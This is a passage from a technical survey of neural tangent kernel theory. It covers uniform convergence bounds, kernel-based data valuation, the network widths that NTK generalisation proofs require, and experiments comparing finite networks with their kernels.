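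Two replies keep uniform convergence but apply it differently. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, compare the learned predictor with a better-behaved substitute. In linear regression with more parameters than examples, the substitute is the interpolant that the same inputs would give without label noise. They prove that no uniform bound can account for the error of the original interpolant, but that one works for the substitute when the eigenvalues decay in a way that makes overfitting benign. They then bound the difference between the two predictors separately. The method is more useful to theorists than to users, who do not have the noise-free labels.

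The other reply, in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020), restricts the class to low-norm functions that fit the training labels exactly. The reversed dataset is then no longer a counterexample, because the classifier does not fit it. In the paper's linear problem, bounds over the whole norm ball cannot show any learning, but the restricted bound proves that the minimum-norm interpolant's error converges to the lowest possible value.

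Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, calculated how much each step loosens the bound. They studied a two-layer network with random hidden weights and trained output weights, fitted to a linear target, with n growing in proportion to d. They derived formulas for the best possible uniform bound over a norm ball slightly larger than needed, the best possible bound over the interpolating functions in that ball, and the true squared error of the minimum-norm interpolant. The table gives the rates for a very wide network. With noisy labels, the rates are for the amount by which each quantity exceeds the noise variance.

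| | Exact labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform bound over the norm ball | n^(−1/2) | grows as n^(1/2) |
| Uniform bound over interpolators only | n^(−1) | constant |
| True error | n^(−2) | n^(−1) |

Yang and colleagues got these rates by evaluating their formulas numerically, and the formulas rest on some unproved assumptions about random matrices. Since they computed the best possible uniform bounds, a better proof of the norm bound cannot close the gap. With exact labels, the true error falls at the same rate as in the example with two sizes of eigenvalue.

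### Ranking training examples

The label norm can still be useful for ranking, because it can be computed without training. Ki, Choi and Chung (2023), in *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model*, score each training example by how much yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y falls when they remove it. This complexity-gap score is the rise in squared norm that Liang and Recht calculated, with the example added last. For two inputs with x·x′ = 0.9, the second example scores 0.26 if its label matches the first example's label and 15.5 if it does not. One matrix inversion, which takes on the order of n³ operations, gives all n scores.

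Examples that are hard for a network should have high scores. On CIFAR-100, the scores' rank correlations with three older difficulty scores, all of which require training, were between 0.29 and 0.53. When Ki and colleagues used H∞ instead of its inverse, the correlations dropped to between 0.09 and 0.24.

They also deleted training images in order of score and trained residual networks on the rest, averaging over five runs. They could remove the 40% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest scores, or 20% of CIFAR-100, and lose less than one percentage point of test accuracy. This was competitive with scores that need training and much better than random deletion. In another test they gave 20% of the images random labels. On Fashion-MNIST, checking images from the highest score down found the wrong labels almost as fast as possible. On CIFAR-100 the scores separated wrong labels from correct ones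 less clearly.

These are good results for a formula derived from a two-layer network without convolutions, but they do not support using the bound to measure how good a dataset is. Deleting the high-scoring examples lowers the label norm most, so judging datasets by the bound would favour this deletion. In the experiments, however, it made test accuracy fall fastest. The theorem doesn't apply after the deletion, because the remaining examples are no longer independent draws from the test distribution. The score measures how unusual an example is, and an unusual example may be mislabelled or especially informative.

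In 2022, Wu and colleagues applied an NTK generalisation bound to data valuation, as *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) notes. More recent methods use the kernel but not the norm. Data Shapley values an example by how much it improves test performance on average when added to random subsets of the data, which normally requires retraining the model many times. A 2024 method called FreeShap replaces the retraining with ridge regression on the tangent kernel of a pretrained network. Shin, Rho and Kang (2026), in *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley*, speed this up by as much as 22 times with a low-rank approximation of the kernel matrix K, with comparable results on three tasks. Both methods measure the accuracy of the kernel's predictions on labelled test data and don't compute the label norm yᵀK⁻¹y, so their success is evidence for the kernel but not for the bound.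 Shin and colleagues also note that without a ridge penalty their stability guarantee would depend on the smallest eigenvalue, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. The label norm has the same weakness because it inverts K without a penalty.

### Ranking kernels and architectures

Comparing kernels is harder than comparing labels, because the error also depends on eigenvalues that don't affect the norm. In the example with 10 large eigenvalues, we can keep the target's eigenvalue of 0.025 and spread the total of the other nine over the 100,000 small ones. The sum of the eigenvalues and the target's norm stay the same. At n = 1,000 the leading term falls very slightly and still rounds to 0.28, but the predicted error rises from 0.010 to 0.019. Ranking the two kernels by the bound would therefore put the worse one first.

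On real images, the fits of Wei and colleagues are more encouraging. They compared the tangent kernels of randomly initialised and pretrained networks with the same architecture on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On all three datasets, the pretrained kernel's error fell faster with n, and the fitted exponents imply that its label norm grew more slowly. The pretrained kernels' eigenvalues decay more slowly, which by itself would make learning harder, but these kernels did better because the labels lay more along their leading eigenvectors.

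Some methods rank architectures without using labels. For example, *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* (Chen, Gong and Wang, 2021) ranks untrained convolutional networks partly by the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix. That ratio indicates how evenly a network will train, but it is the same for true and random labels, so it cannot measure how well a kernel suits a task.

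### Neural bandits

The label norm also appears in the theory of contextual bandits, where a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees the reward only for the chosen option. In *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, Zhou, Li and Gu (2020) give an algorithm that adds an uncertainty term, computed from the network's gradients, to the network's predicted reward for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. They bound the regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option. Over T rounds, the bound grows roughly as √T, multiplied by a factor that increases with the effective dimension of the kernel and with S, an upper bound on √(2hᵀH⁻¹h). H is the NTK matrix for all the options in all the rounds, and h lists their expected rewards.

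S also sets how much weight the algorithm should give to uncertainty. If the reward function has a finite RKHS norm, that norm bounds hᵀH⁻¹h, as it bounds the label norm in regression. But the learner doesn't know the rewards h in advance, so it can't compute hᵀH⁻¹h. In practice, one has to guess S or tune the exploration weight by trial.

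## How wide must a network be for the bounds to apply?

The bounds of Arora and colleagues and of Cao and Gu do not include the width m, so they do not get worse as the network grows. But both hold only above a minimum width. For 10,000 training examples, Cao and Gu's theorem requires about 10²⁸ neurons per layer, while Arora and colleagues used 10,000 neurons in their experiments.

### What the width has to guarantee

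The proofs replace the network with its linearisation, and the network's own kernel with its infinite-width limit. Each replacement causes an error that shrinks as the width m grows. The threshold is the width at which these errors together add no more than order 1/√n to the bound, and above it extra neurons make no difference to the guarantee.

At initialisation and throughout training, the kernel matrix of a two-layer network must differ from H∞ by much less than λ₀, the smallest eigenvalue of H∞. All its eigenvalues then stay positive, so gradient descent can still fit the labels in every direction.

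The first requirement is easier to meet. Each entry of the initial matrix is an average over m independent neurons, so its error is about 1/√m. The matrix has n² entries, so the Frobenius norm of the error (the square root of the sum of the squared errors) is about n/√m. Ignoring logarithms, this is small relative to λ₀ once m is well above n²/λ₀². Keeping the matrix close during training takes far more neurons.

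### Where n⁶/λ₀⁴ comes from

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent brings the training loss of a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network to zero if no two inputs are parallel. In the version that Arora and colleagues state, a width of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴κ²δ³) is enough, where κ is the scale of the initial weights and δ is the failure probability. The proof reaches this figure in four steps:

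1. No neuron moves further than ρ, of order n/(λ₀√(mδ)), during training. One factor of √n in ρ comes from adding up the n residuals, and the other from the initial length of the residual vector, which is of order √(n/δ).
2. The share of neurons that can switch on or off for a given input is of order ρ/κ, so each entry of the kernel matrix changes by about that much on average.
3. Adding up the changes in all n² entries gives n²ρ/κ. Turning this average into a statement that holds with high probability costs a factor of 1/δ, so the total change is of order n³/(√m·λ₀κδ^(3/2)).
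4. The total must be below a fraction of λ₀, so √m must be at least of order n³/(λ₀²κδ^(3/2)). Squaring this gives the threshold.

One power of n comes from the distance each neuron moves and two come from the number of matrix entries. Small eigenvalues enter the width requirement twice, because they prolong training and reduce the change in the matrix that the proof can tolerate. Solving for the width then requires squaring, which doubles all the exponents.

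Part of this width requirement comes from slack in the proof. If all n² entries change by similar amounts, the Frobenius norm of the change is only n times the typical amount, rather than n² times. Bounding each entry separately with high probability would reduce the threshold to order n⁴/(λ₀⁴κ²), ignoring the dependence on δ.

For 10,000 examples, n⁶ alone is 10²⁴. If two training inputs have x·x′ = 0.99, λ₀ is at most 0.027, which multiplies the threshold by at least 1.8 million. A failure probability of 1% multiplies it by another million. For inputs spread uniformly over the sphere, λ₀ also falls at least as fast as n^(−1/(d−1)), so in three dimensions the threshold grows at least as fast as n⁸.

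The results of Arora and colleagues need more width than this. Their formula for the training error holds to within ε when the width is of order n⁷/(λ₀⁴κ²δ⁴ε²) and κ is at most of order εδ/√n. Together these conditions require on the order of n⁸/(λ₀⁴δ⁶ε⁴) neurons.

The generalisation bound requires the width m to exceed κ⁻² times an unspecified polynomial, which we can work out from the lemmas in the proof. The strictest condition comes from the distance the weights travel, which the proof must bound to within an additive constant. Small errors in the predictions accumulate over training and change this distance by up to order n⁴/(√m·λ₀³κδ²). Keeping that change below a constant takes of order n⁸/(λ₀⁶κ²δ⁴) neurons. Since κ can be at most of order λ₀δ/n, the width must be at least of order n¹⁰/(λ₀⁸δ⁶), or more than 10⁴⁰ neurons for 10,000 examples.

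### Where n⁷ comes from

Cao and Gu's Theorem 3.3 holds at a width of order n⁷·log(1/δ), times a polynomial in the depth L and the radius R of the reference class. The smallest eigenvalue does not appear. The power of n comes from comparing the distance SGD may travel with the distance over which the linear approximation is accurate.

Ignoring L, R and logarithms, the approximation error ε must be of order 1/√n to match the other terms of the bound. If each layer moves by ω, the error is of order √m·ω^(4/3), so ω can be at most ε^(3/4)·m^(−3/8). To limit how far SGD actually travels, Cao and Gu add up the lengths of all n steps as if they pointed in the same direction. This gives √(n/m), or 1/(ε√m). The condition is then

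1/(ε√m) ≤ ε^(3/4)·m^(−3/8),

which simplifies to m^(1/8) ≥ ε^(−7/4), or m ≥ ε^(−14) = n⁷.

Extra width shortens the distance travelled only slightly faster than it shrinks the region where the approximation is accurate, so the proof has to raise every other factor to the eighth power. Its condition on the width contains L⁵⁶, of which L⁴² remains after substituting for ε. With five layers, L⁴² multiplies the threshold by another 10²⁹.

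Most of the exponent comes from allowing for the worst case, in which all the steps point in the same direction. If SGD moved no further from initialisation than the reference weights, which are a distance of order 1/√m away, the same calculation would give n³.

The kernel-matrix form of their bound has no explicit width threshold, because it relies on Jacot and colleagues' theorem that the kernel converges as the width goes to infinity, which does not give a rate. λ₀ matters here too, because the inverse of the network's kernel matrix must be close to the inverse of Θ.

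### How a margin reduces the width

Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, removed the powers of n from the width requirement for classification with two-layer ReLU networks. The width only has to exceed a power of the logarithms of n, 1/ε and 1/δ, where ε is now the error rate on new data. Up to logarithms, gradient descent reaches this error rate in about 1/ε steps with about 1/ε² examples, and SGD needs only about 1/ε examples.

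The width also depends on a margin γ. Consider functions of the form

g(x) = average over w of v(w)·x, counting only neurons w that are active on x,

where w is a random initial weight vector and v(w) is a vector of length at most 1. Every such function has an RKHS norm of at most 1 under the kernel H∞. The data have margin γ if one of these functions satisfies y·g(x) ≥ γ at every input. Dividing g by γ gives a function of norm at most 1/γ with the right sign and a size of at least 1 everywhere. The smallest value of ỹᵀ(H∞)⁻¹ỹ over targets ỹ with the right signs and sizes of at least 1 therefore never exceeds 1/γ², however large the sample. For classification, a margin is thus a stronger version of assuming a target of finite norm.

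A margin reduces the required width because it limits how far each neuron moves. Moving the weights a distance of order 1/γ, up to logarithms, towards g is enough to classify every example confidently, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then close to zero. Until that point, each step moves the weights towards g by at least γ times the size of the error signal. The error signals therefore sum to order 1/γ² over training, and no neuron moves further than about 1/(γ²√m). The corresponding distance in the proof of Du and colleagues was n/(λ₀√m).

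The tolerance is also larger because the proof only has to preserve the margin on each example. The share of neurons that switch must therefore be small relative to a power of γ instead of λ₀. Making this hold for all n examples at once introduces a factor of log n instead of n².

The margin γ is positive for any finite training set without parallel inputs, but it can be very small. If the labels are random coin tosses, the average margin is at most 1/√(2n) by the Rademacher bound for functions of norm 1, which is 0.007 for 10,000 examples. A width that grows as a power of 1/γ then grows as a power of n again. The small width is therefore enough only when the kernel can separate the labels with a large margin.

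A guarantee for new data also requires the margin to hold at every input the distribution can produce. This excludes random label errors, which could give the same input either label. It also requires g to change by at least 2γ between two inputs with different labels, and with γ = 0.1 such inputs must be at least 6 degrees apart.

A margin assumption reduces the required width only if the proof uses it to limit how far the weights move. Cao and Gu also derive a result for data with a margin, but it still requires a width of order n⁷.

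*How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2019) extended the logarithmic width requirement to deep ReLU networks trained by gradient descent or SGD. This result also concerns classification of separable data.

### Deep networks for regression

*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) gives explicit width thresholds for deep regression networks. The networks have L hidden layers of m neurons each and a smooth activation function such as tanh. Input vectors have length 1, labels may be noisy, and the output weights stay fixed.

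They compare the network after T steps of size η with kernel gradient descent, which is the same algorithm applied directly to a function in the infinite-width kernel's RKHS. With high probability, the mean squared difference between the two predictions on new inputs is at most of order

Cᴸ·d(ηT)⁴/m,

up to logarithms, where C depends on the activation function. This holds if m is at least of order Cᴸ·d(ηT)⁴ and ηT is at most of order n/(Cᴸ log(n/δ)).

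The proof makes three comparisons. The trained network differs from its linearisation by order (ηT)³/m in squared distance. The linearisation differs from gradient descent with the network's own initial kernel by order (ηT)⁴/m. The largest difference between that initial kernel and its limit is of order √(d/m), and replacing one with the other changes the predictions by at most (ηT)² times this difference. The squared change is therefore at most of order d(ηT)⁴/m, the largest of the three.

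The sample size affects this gap only through the training time. Du and colleagues train until the network fits every label, which takes a time proportional to 1/λ₀. Zhou and colleagues stop after about n^(1/(2β+γ)) steps, where β is the smoothness of the target relative to the kernel and γ is now the capacity, not the margin. Kernel gradient descent then has the optimal squared error, of order n^(−2β/(2β+γ)). The network matches this rate if the gap is no larger, which requires

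m ≥ Cᴸ·d·n^((2β+4)/(2β+γ)),

up to logarithms and for 2β + γ > 1. For a target of finite norm (β = 1/2) and γ = 1, the exponent is 2.5, so 10,000 examples need 10¹⁰ neurons per layer before the factors d and Cᴸ. A smoother target with β = 1 reduces the exponent to 2. For a kernel with a much smaller function space, where γ is close to 0, the exponent at β = 1/2 approaches 5, because the optimal error is then smaller and training takes longer.

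For SGD that draws one random training example per step, the gap is of order Cᴸ·d(ηT)⁵/m plus η, so the step size must shrink at the same rate as the error. The required width grows as n raised to the power (2β+5)/(2β+γ). At β = 1/2 and γ = 1 this power is 3, which gives 10¹² neurons for 10,000 examples. But SGD needs only about n gradient evaluations, while gradient descent needs about n^1.5.

The theorem also requires a minimum sample size, which is about two billion examples for gradient descent at β = 1/2, γ = 1 and a failure probability of 1%. The figure of 10¹⁰ neurons therefore only illustrates the scaling. The sample-size requirement appears to be a loose way of ensuring that ηT is small enough compared with n.

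In a companion paper, Zhou and colleagues prove the same rate for deep ReLU networks. The required width is polynomial in depth,

m ≥ L¹⁴·max( L⁸d³·n^(7/(2β+γ)), n^((6β+12)/(2β+γ)) ),

up to logarithms. The second exponent is exactly three times the one for smooth activations. At β = 1/2 and γ = 1 it is 7.5, which gives 10³⁰ neurons for 10,000 examples. It is larger because the proof for ReLU networks shows only that the squared gap falls as m^(−1/3), instead of 1/m, so reducing the gap tenfold takes a network 1,000 times as wide. Neither theorem assumes a positive smallest eigenvalue.

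Both papers pair the neurons of the last hidden layer so that the initial output is zero. This leaves the kernel of a two-layer network unchanged, but in a deeper network any small change to an earlier layer affects both neurons in a pair equally, so its effect cancels in the output. The kernel therefore contains only the last hidden layer's contribution, even though training updates all the hidden layers. Subtracting two identical copies of the whole network would also make the initial output zero, but would keep every layer's contribution in the kernel.

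### What is necessary

All these thresholds are sufficient conditions, so a narrower network may still satisfy the bounds. The widths in the table leave out constants, logarithms and the factors that depend on κ, δ, R, depth and margin. The figures for n = 10,000 also leave out the factors in λ₀ and d. The last row assumes d < n, which makes the second term in the maximum larger. The table includes Nguyen and Mücke's result for two-layer networks, which Zhou and colleagues list for comparison. The regression rows assume β = 1/2 and γ = 1.

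| Result | Network and task | Sufficient width | For n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | two-layer ReLU, fitting the training data | n⁶/λ₀⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Arora and colleagues | two-layer ReLU, generalisation bound | n¹⁰/λ₀⁸, from their lemmas | 10⁴⁰ |
| Cao and Gu | deep ReLU, classification | n⁷ | 10²⁸ |
| Ji and Telgarsky | two-layer ReLU, classification with a margin | a power of log n | depends on the margin |
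| Nguyen and Mücke | two-layer smooth, regression | d⁵√n | 10² |
| Zhou and colleagues | deep smooth, regression | d·n^2.5 | 10¹⁰ |
| Zhou and colleagues | deep ReLU, regression | n^7.5 | 10³⁰ |

The factors missing from the last column can change which threshold is higher. With d = 784, as for MNIST images, d⁵ is about 3 × 10¹⁴, so the threshold of Nguyen and Mücke is higher than that of Zhou and colleagues for smooth networks of moderate depth. Even so, the range of values in the table suggests that many of the exponents depend more on the method of proof than on how networks behave.

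If only the first layer of a two-layer network trains, the width must be at least n/d for the network's linearisation to fit arbitrary labels. The gradient vectors have md entries, so at most md of them can be linearly independent, and if md is less than n, the network's kernel matrix is singular. For 10,000 MNIST images, this minimum width is only 13 neurons.

A network must be wider to follow the infinite-width kernel closely. The initial kernel of a two-layer network is an average over m random neurons, so its predictions should differ from the limit by about 1/√m, or 1/m in squared distance. At β = 1/2 and γ = 1, keeping the squared distance below the optimal squared error of n^(−1/2) requires a width of order √n. This rough estimate has the same power of n as Nguyen and Mücke's threshold, so for smooth two-layer networks the threshold's dependence on n may have little room for improvement.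 But the estimate concerns only how closely a network can follow the kernel, and a narrower network that departs from the kernel may still predict well.

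## Do networks of ordinary width behave as the kernel predicts?

*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the predictions of sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU networks stay close to the kernel's at every input throughout training. Networks of ordinary width are far narrower than the proofs require, so the proofs do not settle whether they behave the same way. In most experiments with image classifiers, these networks follow the kernel only for a short time. The kernel itself then changes, and the network usually ends with a lower error than the fixed kernel.

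### Output scale matters as well as width

Suppose that a network's initial output differs from the labels by r, its gradient with respect to the weights has norm s, and its second derivatives have norm c. To close the gap, the weights must move about r/s, which changes the gradient by about cr/s, or about cr/s² relative to its initial size. For the squared loss, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, prove that this ratio controls how far training departs from the linearisation.

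Multiplying the output by a factor α multiplies both s and c by α, so the number shrinks as 1/α as long as the initial output stays at zero. Almost any smooth model, even a narrow one, therefore enters the kernel regime if its output scale is large enough.

For a two-layer network whose output is α times a sum over m neurons, s² grows like mα² and c like α, so the number is about 1/(mα). The bounds of Arora and colleagues and of Cao and Gu use α = 1/√m, which makes the number about 1/√m, or 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. With α = 1/m, it is about 1 at every width, so even an infinitely wide network does not become lazy, and its training follows the mean-field limit instead. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) describes a scaling scheme called µP (maximal update parametrisation), under which the weights still move appreciably in very wide networks. For one hidden layer, µP is equivalent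 to the mean-field scaling.

Chizat and colleagues compared the two scalings on inputs with 100 dimensions, with labels from a network of three ReLU neurons. As they widened the trained network, its test error stayed near zero with α = 1/m but became high with α = 1/√m. In another experiment they kept the width at 50 neurons and increased the size of the initial weights, with the initial output held at zero. The test error rose until it levelled off at the error of the linearised model.

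### The conditions that practice breaks

The bounds require small steps, a nearly constant kernel and a negligible initial output. Arora and colleagues' experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 shows how hard it is to meet all three conditions at once. Their theorem allows a learning rate of order λ₀/n², which is at most 5 × 10⁻⁹ for 10,000 examples, but they used 0.001.

Their network had m = 10,000 neurons and initial weights of scale κ = 0.01. If it stayed linear in its weights, the 5,000 or so neurons active at an input x would have to change wᵣ·x by an average of 2/√m = 0.02 to move the output from zero to a label of ±1. But the starting values of wᵣ·x have a standard deviation of only 0.01, so many neurons must switch on or off during training. The network therefore cannot have stayed in the kernel regime. Reducing the average change to a tenth of κ would take four million neurons.

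Raising κ to 1 would also make the change relatively small, but the initial output would then have a standard deviation of about 0.7, almost as large as the labels. Initialising the neurons in cancelling pairs avoids this conflict, but ordinary networks are not initialised that way. Kim, Lozano and Yang (2020), in *A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks*, object that the earlier bounds hold only if the network's scaling factor shrinks as the sample grows. Their tighter analysis removes this requirement.

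The conditions for kernel behaviour are harder to meet in deeper networks. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, trained fully connected ReLU and sigmoid networks with different initial variances. When the variance is large enough for gradients to grow from layer to layer, the kernel of a sufficiently deep network is random at initialisation and changes a lot during training. When gradients shrink from layer to layer, the network stays in the kernel regime but quickly becomes untrainable as depth increases.

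*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) lists proofs in which the required width grows with depth L, as L⁶ in one and exponentially in another. It also warns that a finite network's predictions can differ greatly from those of the infinite-width limit.

### Linearised networks on CIFAR-10

In the 2019 version of their paper, Chizat and colleagues trained image classifiers with the output multiplied by factors from 1 to 10⁷. Accuracy fell and then levelled off as the network became linear in its weights. They also widened two standard convolutional networks to test whether the extra width helped the linearised versions.

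| Network | Test accuracy, trained normally | Test accuracy, linearised | Training accuracy, linearised |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 8 times as wide | 89.7% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-18, 7 times as wide | 91.0% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

The last column shows that the linearised networks did not finish training, which explains part of the gap. They had more than enough parameters to fit every label, but their kernel matrices had very unequal eigenvalues, so training stalled. Chizat and colleagues cite a better result from a second 2019 paper by Arora, Du and colleagues, which computed the infinite-width kernel exactly for convolutional networks. With an architecture designed to avoid the eigenvalue problem, that kernel reached 77.4% accuracy without data augmentation. This is at least 12 points below the normally trained networks in the table, although the architectures and training procedures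 differ.

Chizat and colleagues also list a method based on random features that reached 84.2%, so the linearised networks did worse than a method that learns no representation. They do not deny that sufficiently wide networks become lazy, but they claim that the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

### Learning curves of networks and their kernels

Either a finite network or its kernel can be more accurate, depending on the sample size and the settings. Lee and colleagues ran a large comparison of finite and infinite networks in 2020, and *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) describes the results of such comparisons as mixed. Bordelon and colleagues and Simon and colleagues found their close agreement in fully connected networks on synthetic data and small image tasks.

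Vyas and colleagues instead compared how fast the error falls as the sample grows. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses on CIFAR-5m, a large set of artificial images that resemble CIFAR-10. They also trained its infinite-width kernel and its empirical kernel, which is formed from the finite network's initial gradients. All three used the same optimiser, and the network was scaled so that all three would coincide at infinite width. The table gives the power of n with which the classification error fell and the resulting number of samples needed to halve it.

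| Model | Error falls as | Samples needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 64 channels | n^(−0.307) | 10 times as many |
| Network, 64 channels, learning rate 3 times higher | n^(−0.333) | 8 times as many |
| Network, 64 channels, learning rate 10 times lower | n^(−0.262) | 14 times as many |
| Network, 16 channels | n^(−0.276) | 12 times as many |
| Network, 1,024 channels | n^(−0.279) | 12 times as many |
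| Infinite-width kernel | n^(−0.213) | 26 times as many |
| Empirical kernel | n^(−0.185) | 42 times as many |

Small steps bring the network closer to the kernel, as the theory predicts, but worsen its learning curve. Switching to full-batch gradient descent, training to convergence or removing momentum changed the network's exponent only slightly.

With 4,000 training images, the empirical kernel kept improving as Vyas and colleagues added channels, while the network improved at first and then got worse, moving towards the infinite-width kernel's error. The network's decline was clearer on a second task, telling whether a house number in a photograph is odd or even, where they could go up to 4,096 channels with 1,000 training images. In both tasks the network did best at an intermediate width.

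The error of the infinite-width kernel, trained to convergence, fell as n^(−0.219). A valid norm bound cannot fall faster than the error it limits, so the label norm yᵀK⁻¹y must grow at least as fast as n^0.56 for as long as this power law holds. The dog and horse labels therefore behave like a target of infinite norm under this kernel, as the labels did in the experiments of Wei and colleagues.

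These results come from small convolutional networks on two binary tasks, and Vyas and colleagues do not claim that they hold for every dataset. They also tested a proposed fix that lets the kernel change but keeps higher-order versions of it constant, and this did not match the network's performance either.

### How quickly the kernel changes

In 2020 Fort and colleagues concluded that the kernel changes rapidly during the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and slowly afterwards. If so, one could treat training as a short phase that builds a kernel, followed by a long phase in the kernel regime with that kernel.

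Vyas and colleagues dispute the second phase. They stopped a network at various points in training on 64,000 images and fitted all the training data with its current kernel. For about 140 batches, roughly half of the first epoch, the kernel hardly changed, and the network's error matched that of its initial kernel. After that the two errors diverged. The error of the current kernel then fell along a straight line on a log-log plot, and it was still falling when the training error dropped below 5% after 32 epochs.

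The measurements are compatible with the earlier ones, because a steady power law looks fast and then slow on linear axes. The disagreement is therefore about whether there is a separate slow phase. Either way, the kernel changes between the start and end of training, so the condition behind both norm bounds fails.

### A test on data drawn from the kernel

Image tasks may suit convolutional networks better than their kernels. Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, removed this advantage by generating the labels from an NTK. They drew 1,000 inputs on the unit sphere in 15 dimensions and sampled the labels from a Gaussian process, a random function whose covariance is the NTK of a network with one hidden layer. They fitted two thirds of the data and tested on the rest, repeating this 50 times.

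Kernel regression with the true kernel had a root mean square error of 0.063. Networks with 10,000 neurons per hidden layer had errors of 0.207 with one hidden layer and 0.192 with two. Adding the second hidden layer reduced the network's error by about 7%, but it changed the error of two versions of the NTK by less than 0.1% and raised the error of a third, which has no bias, by 3%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the equivalence between wide networks and kernel regression does not hold well in practice.

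The gap is large, but it may come partly from training. The kernel formula describes a network whose output starts at zero and which trains for infinite time. These networks started from random weights and trained for 3,000 or 6,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.002. Training is slow to fit the components of the labels along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, and a random function drawn from the kernel has a large share of such components. The experiment shows that a practical training run can end far from the kernel's prediction even on data that suit the kernel perfectly, but it does not show that the theorem is wrong.

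### The kernel after training

One reply is that the kernel still describes the network correctly if it is computed at the end of training instead of the beginning, when its gradient vectors reflect what the network has learned. Vyas and colleagues found support for this in their learning curves. When they trained a network on n images and then ran kernel regression on the same images with the network's final kernel, the regression had almost the same test error as the network.

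In *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (October 2026) show the same effect outside image classification. They took a network that predicts the temperature at which a compound becomes superconducting from its chemical composition alone, and ran ridge regression with the network's kernel before and after training.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Root mean square error |
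|---|---|---|
| Network | 2.11 K | 7.20 K |
| Regression with the trained kernel | 2.24 K | 7.61 K |
| Regression with the untrained kernel | 21.7 K | 31.9 K |

The trained kernel had only a few dominant eigenvalues, and two coordinates captured 92% of the variance in its gradient vectors. It also placed some compounds with similar electronic behaviour close together even though they share no chemical elements. The untrained kernel placed compounds roughly according to their composition.

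But the untrained kernel's error is suspiciously large. The network's average prediction was 17.5 K and its mean error was 2.11 K, so always predicting zero would give a mean error below 20 K. The untrained kernel does worse than this, so it is probably badly conditioned or badly tuned for these inputs. Training improved the kernel greatly, but the comparison may understate what a fixed kernel could achieve.

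Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, obtained a similar match for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Kernel regression with the trained network's gradients reached about the network's own accuracy with relatively few examples. The main obstacle to using such kernels on large datasets is the amount of computation. Computing one directly for a ResNet-50 on the 1.3 million ImageNet images would take at least 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Mahowald and colleagues reduced the computation by up to five orders of magnitude in their own experiments by compressing both the data and the gradients.

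The trained kernel describes the network well, but it cannot be used in the norm bound because the Rademacher argument requires a kernel that does not depend on the training labels. For example, suppose a network f has memorised 10,000 coin-toss labels of ±1, and the kernel is k(x, x′) = f(x)f(x′). Under this kernel f has norm 1, and every diagonal entry of the kernel matrix is 1. The main term of the bound would be 2/√n = 0.02, while the network's true error rate is 50%.

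A valid alternative is to train the network on one half of the data and use its final kernel to fit the other half. The kernel is then independent of the labels it fits, so the norm bound holds for the regression, though not for the network itself. Vyas and colleagues ran this regression on fresh images and again found a learning curve close to the network's. However, the method needs 2n labelled examples to match a network trained on n.

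With a kernel trained on a fixed number of images, the error fell more slowly than the network's as n grew. The kernel from 64,000 images had a lower error than the one from 16,000, but with either kernel the error fell only as about n^(−0.1). Most of the network's gain from additional data therefore comes from improving its kernel.

### Bounds that follow the training path

A kernel that accumulates changes over the whole run can describe a network exactly at any width. Chen, Huang and colleagues, in *Analyzing Generalization of Neural Networks through Loss Path Kernels* (2023), start from gradient flow, under which the weights w move at the rate −(1/n) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(w, zᵢ). Here ℓ(w, z) is the loss on an example z, which consists of an input and its label. The loss on any example z then changes at the rate −(1/n) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(w, z)·∇ℓ(w, zᵢ). Adding this up from time 0 to time T gives

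ℓ(w_T, z) = ℓ(w₀, z) − (1/n) Σᵢ K_T(z, zᵢ), where K_T(z, z′) = ∫₀ᵀ ∇ℓ(w(t), z)·∇ℓ(w(t), z′) dt.

K_T is the loss path kernel. The identity requires no linearisation and no minimum width, only a network and a loss with continuous derivatives. But K_T depends on the training set, so a bound must cover all the kernels that different training sets could produce. One of the paper's two limits on the Rademacher complexity is

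(B/n) · √( max tr K_T + Σ Δᵢⱼ, summed over i ≠ j ),

where B² is an upper limit on the drop in training loss, the maximum is over training sets, and Δᵢⱼ is half the range of K_T(zᵢ, zⱼ) across them. If the kernel were the same for every training set, every Δᵢⱼ would be zero and the formula would reduce to B√(tr K_T)/n, the limit for a fixed kernel. The Δᵢⱼ terms are the price of letting the kernel adapt to the data.

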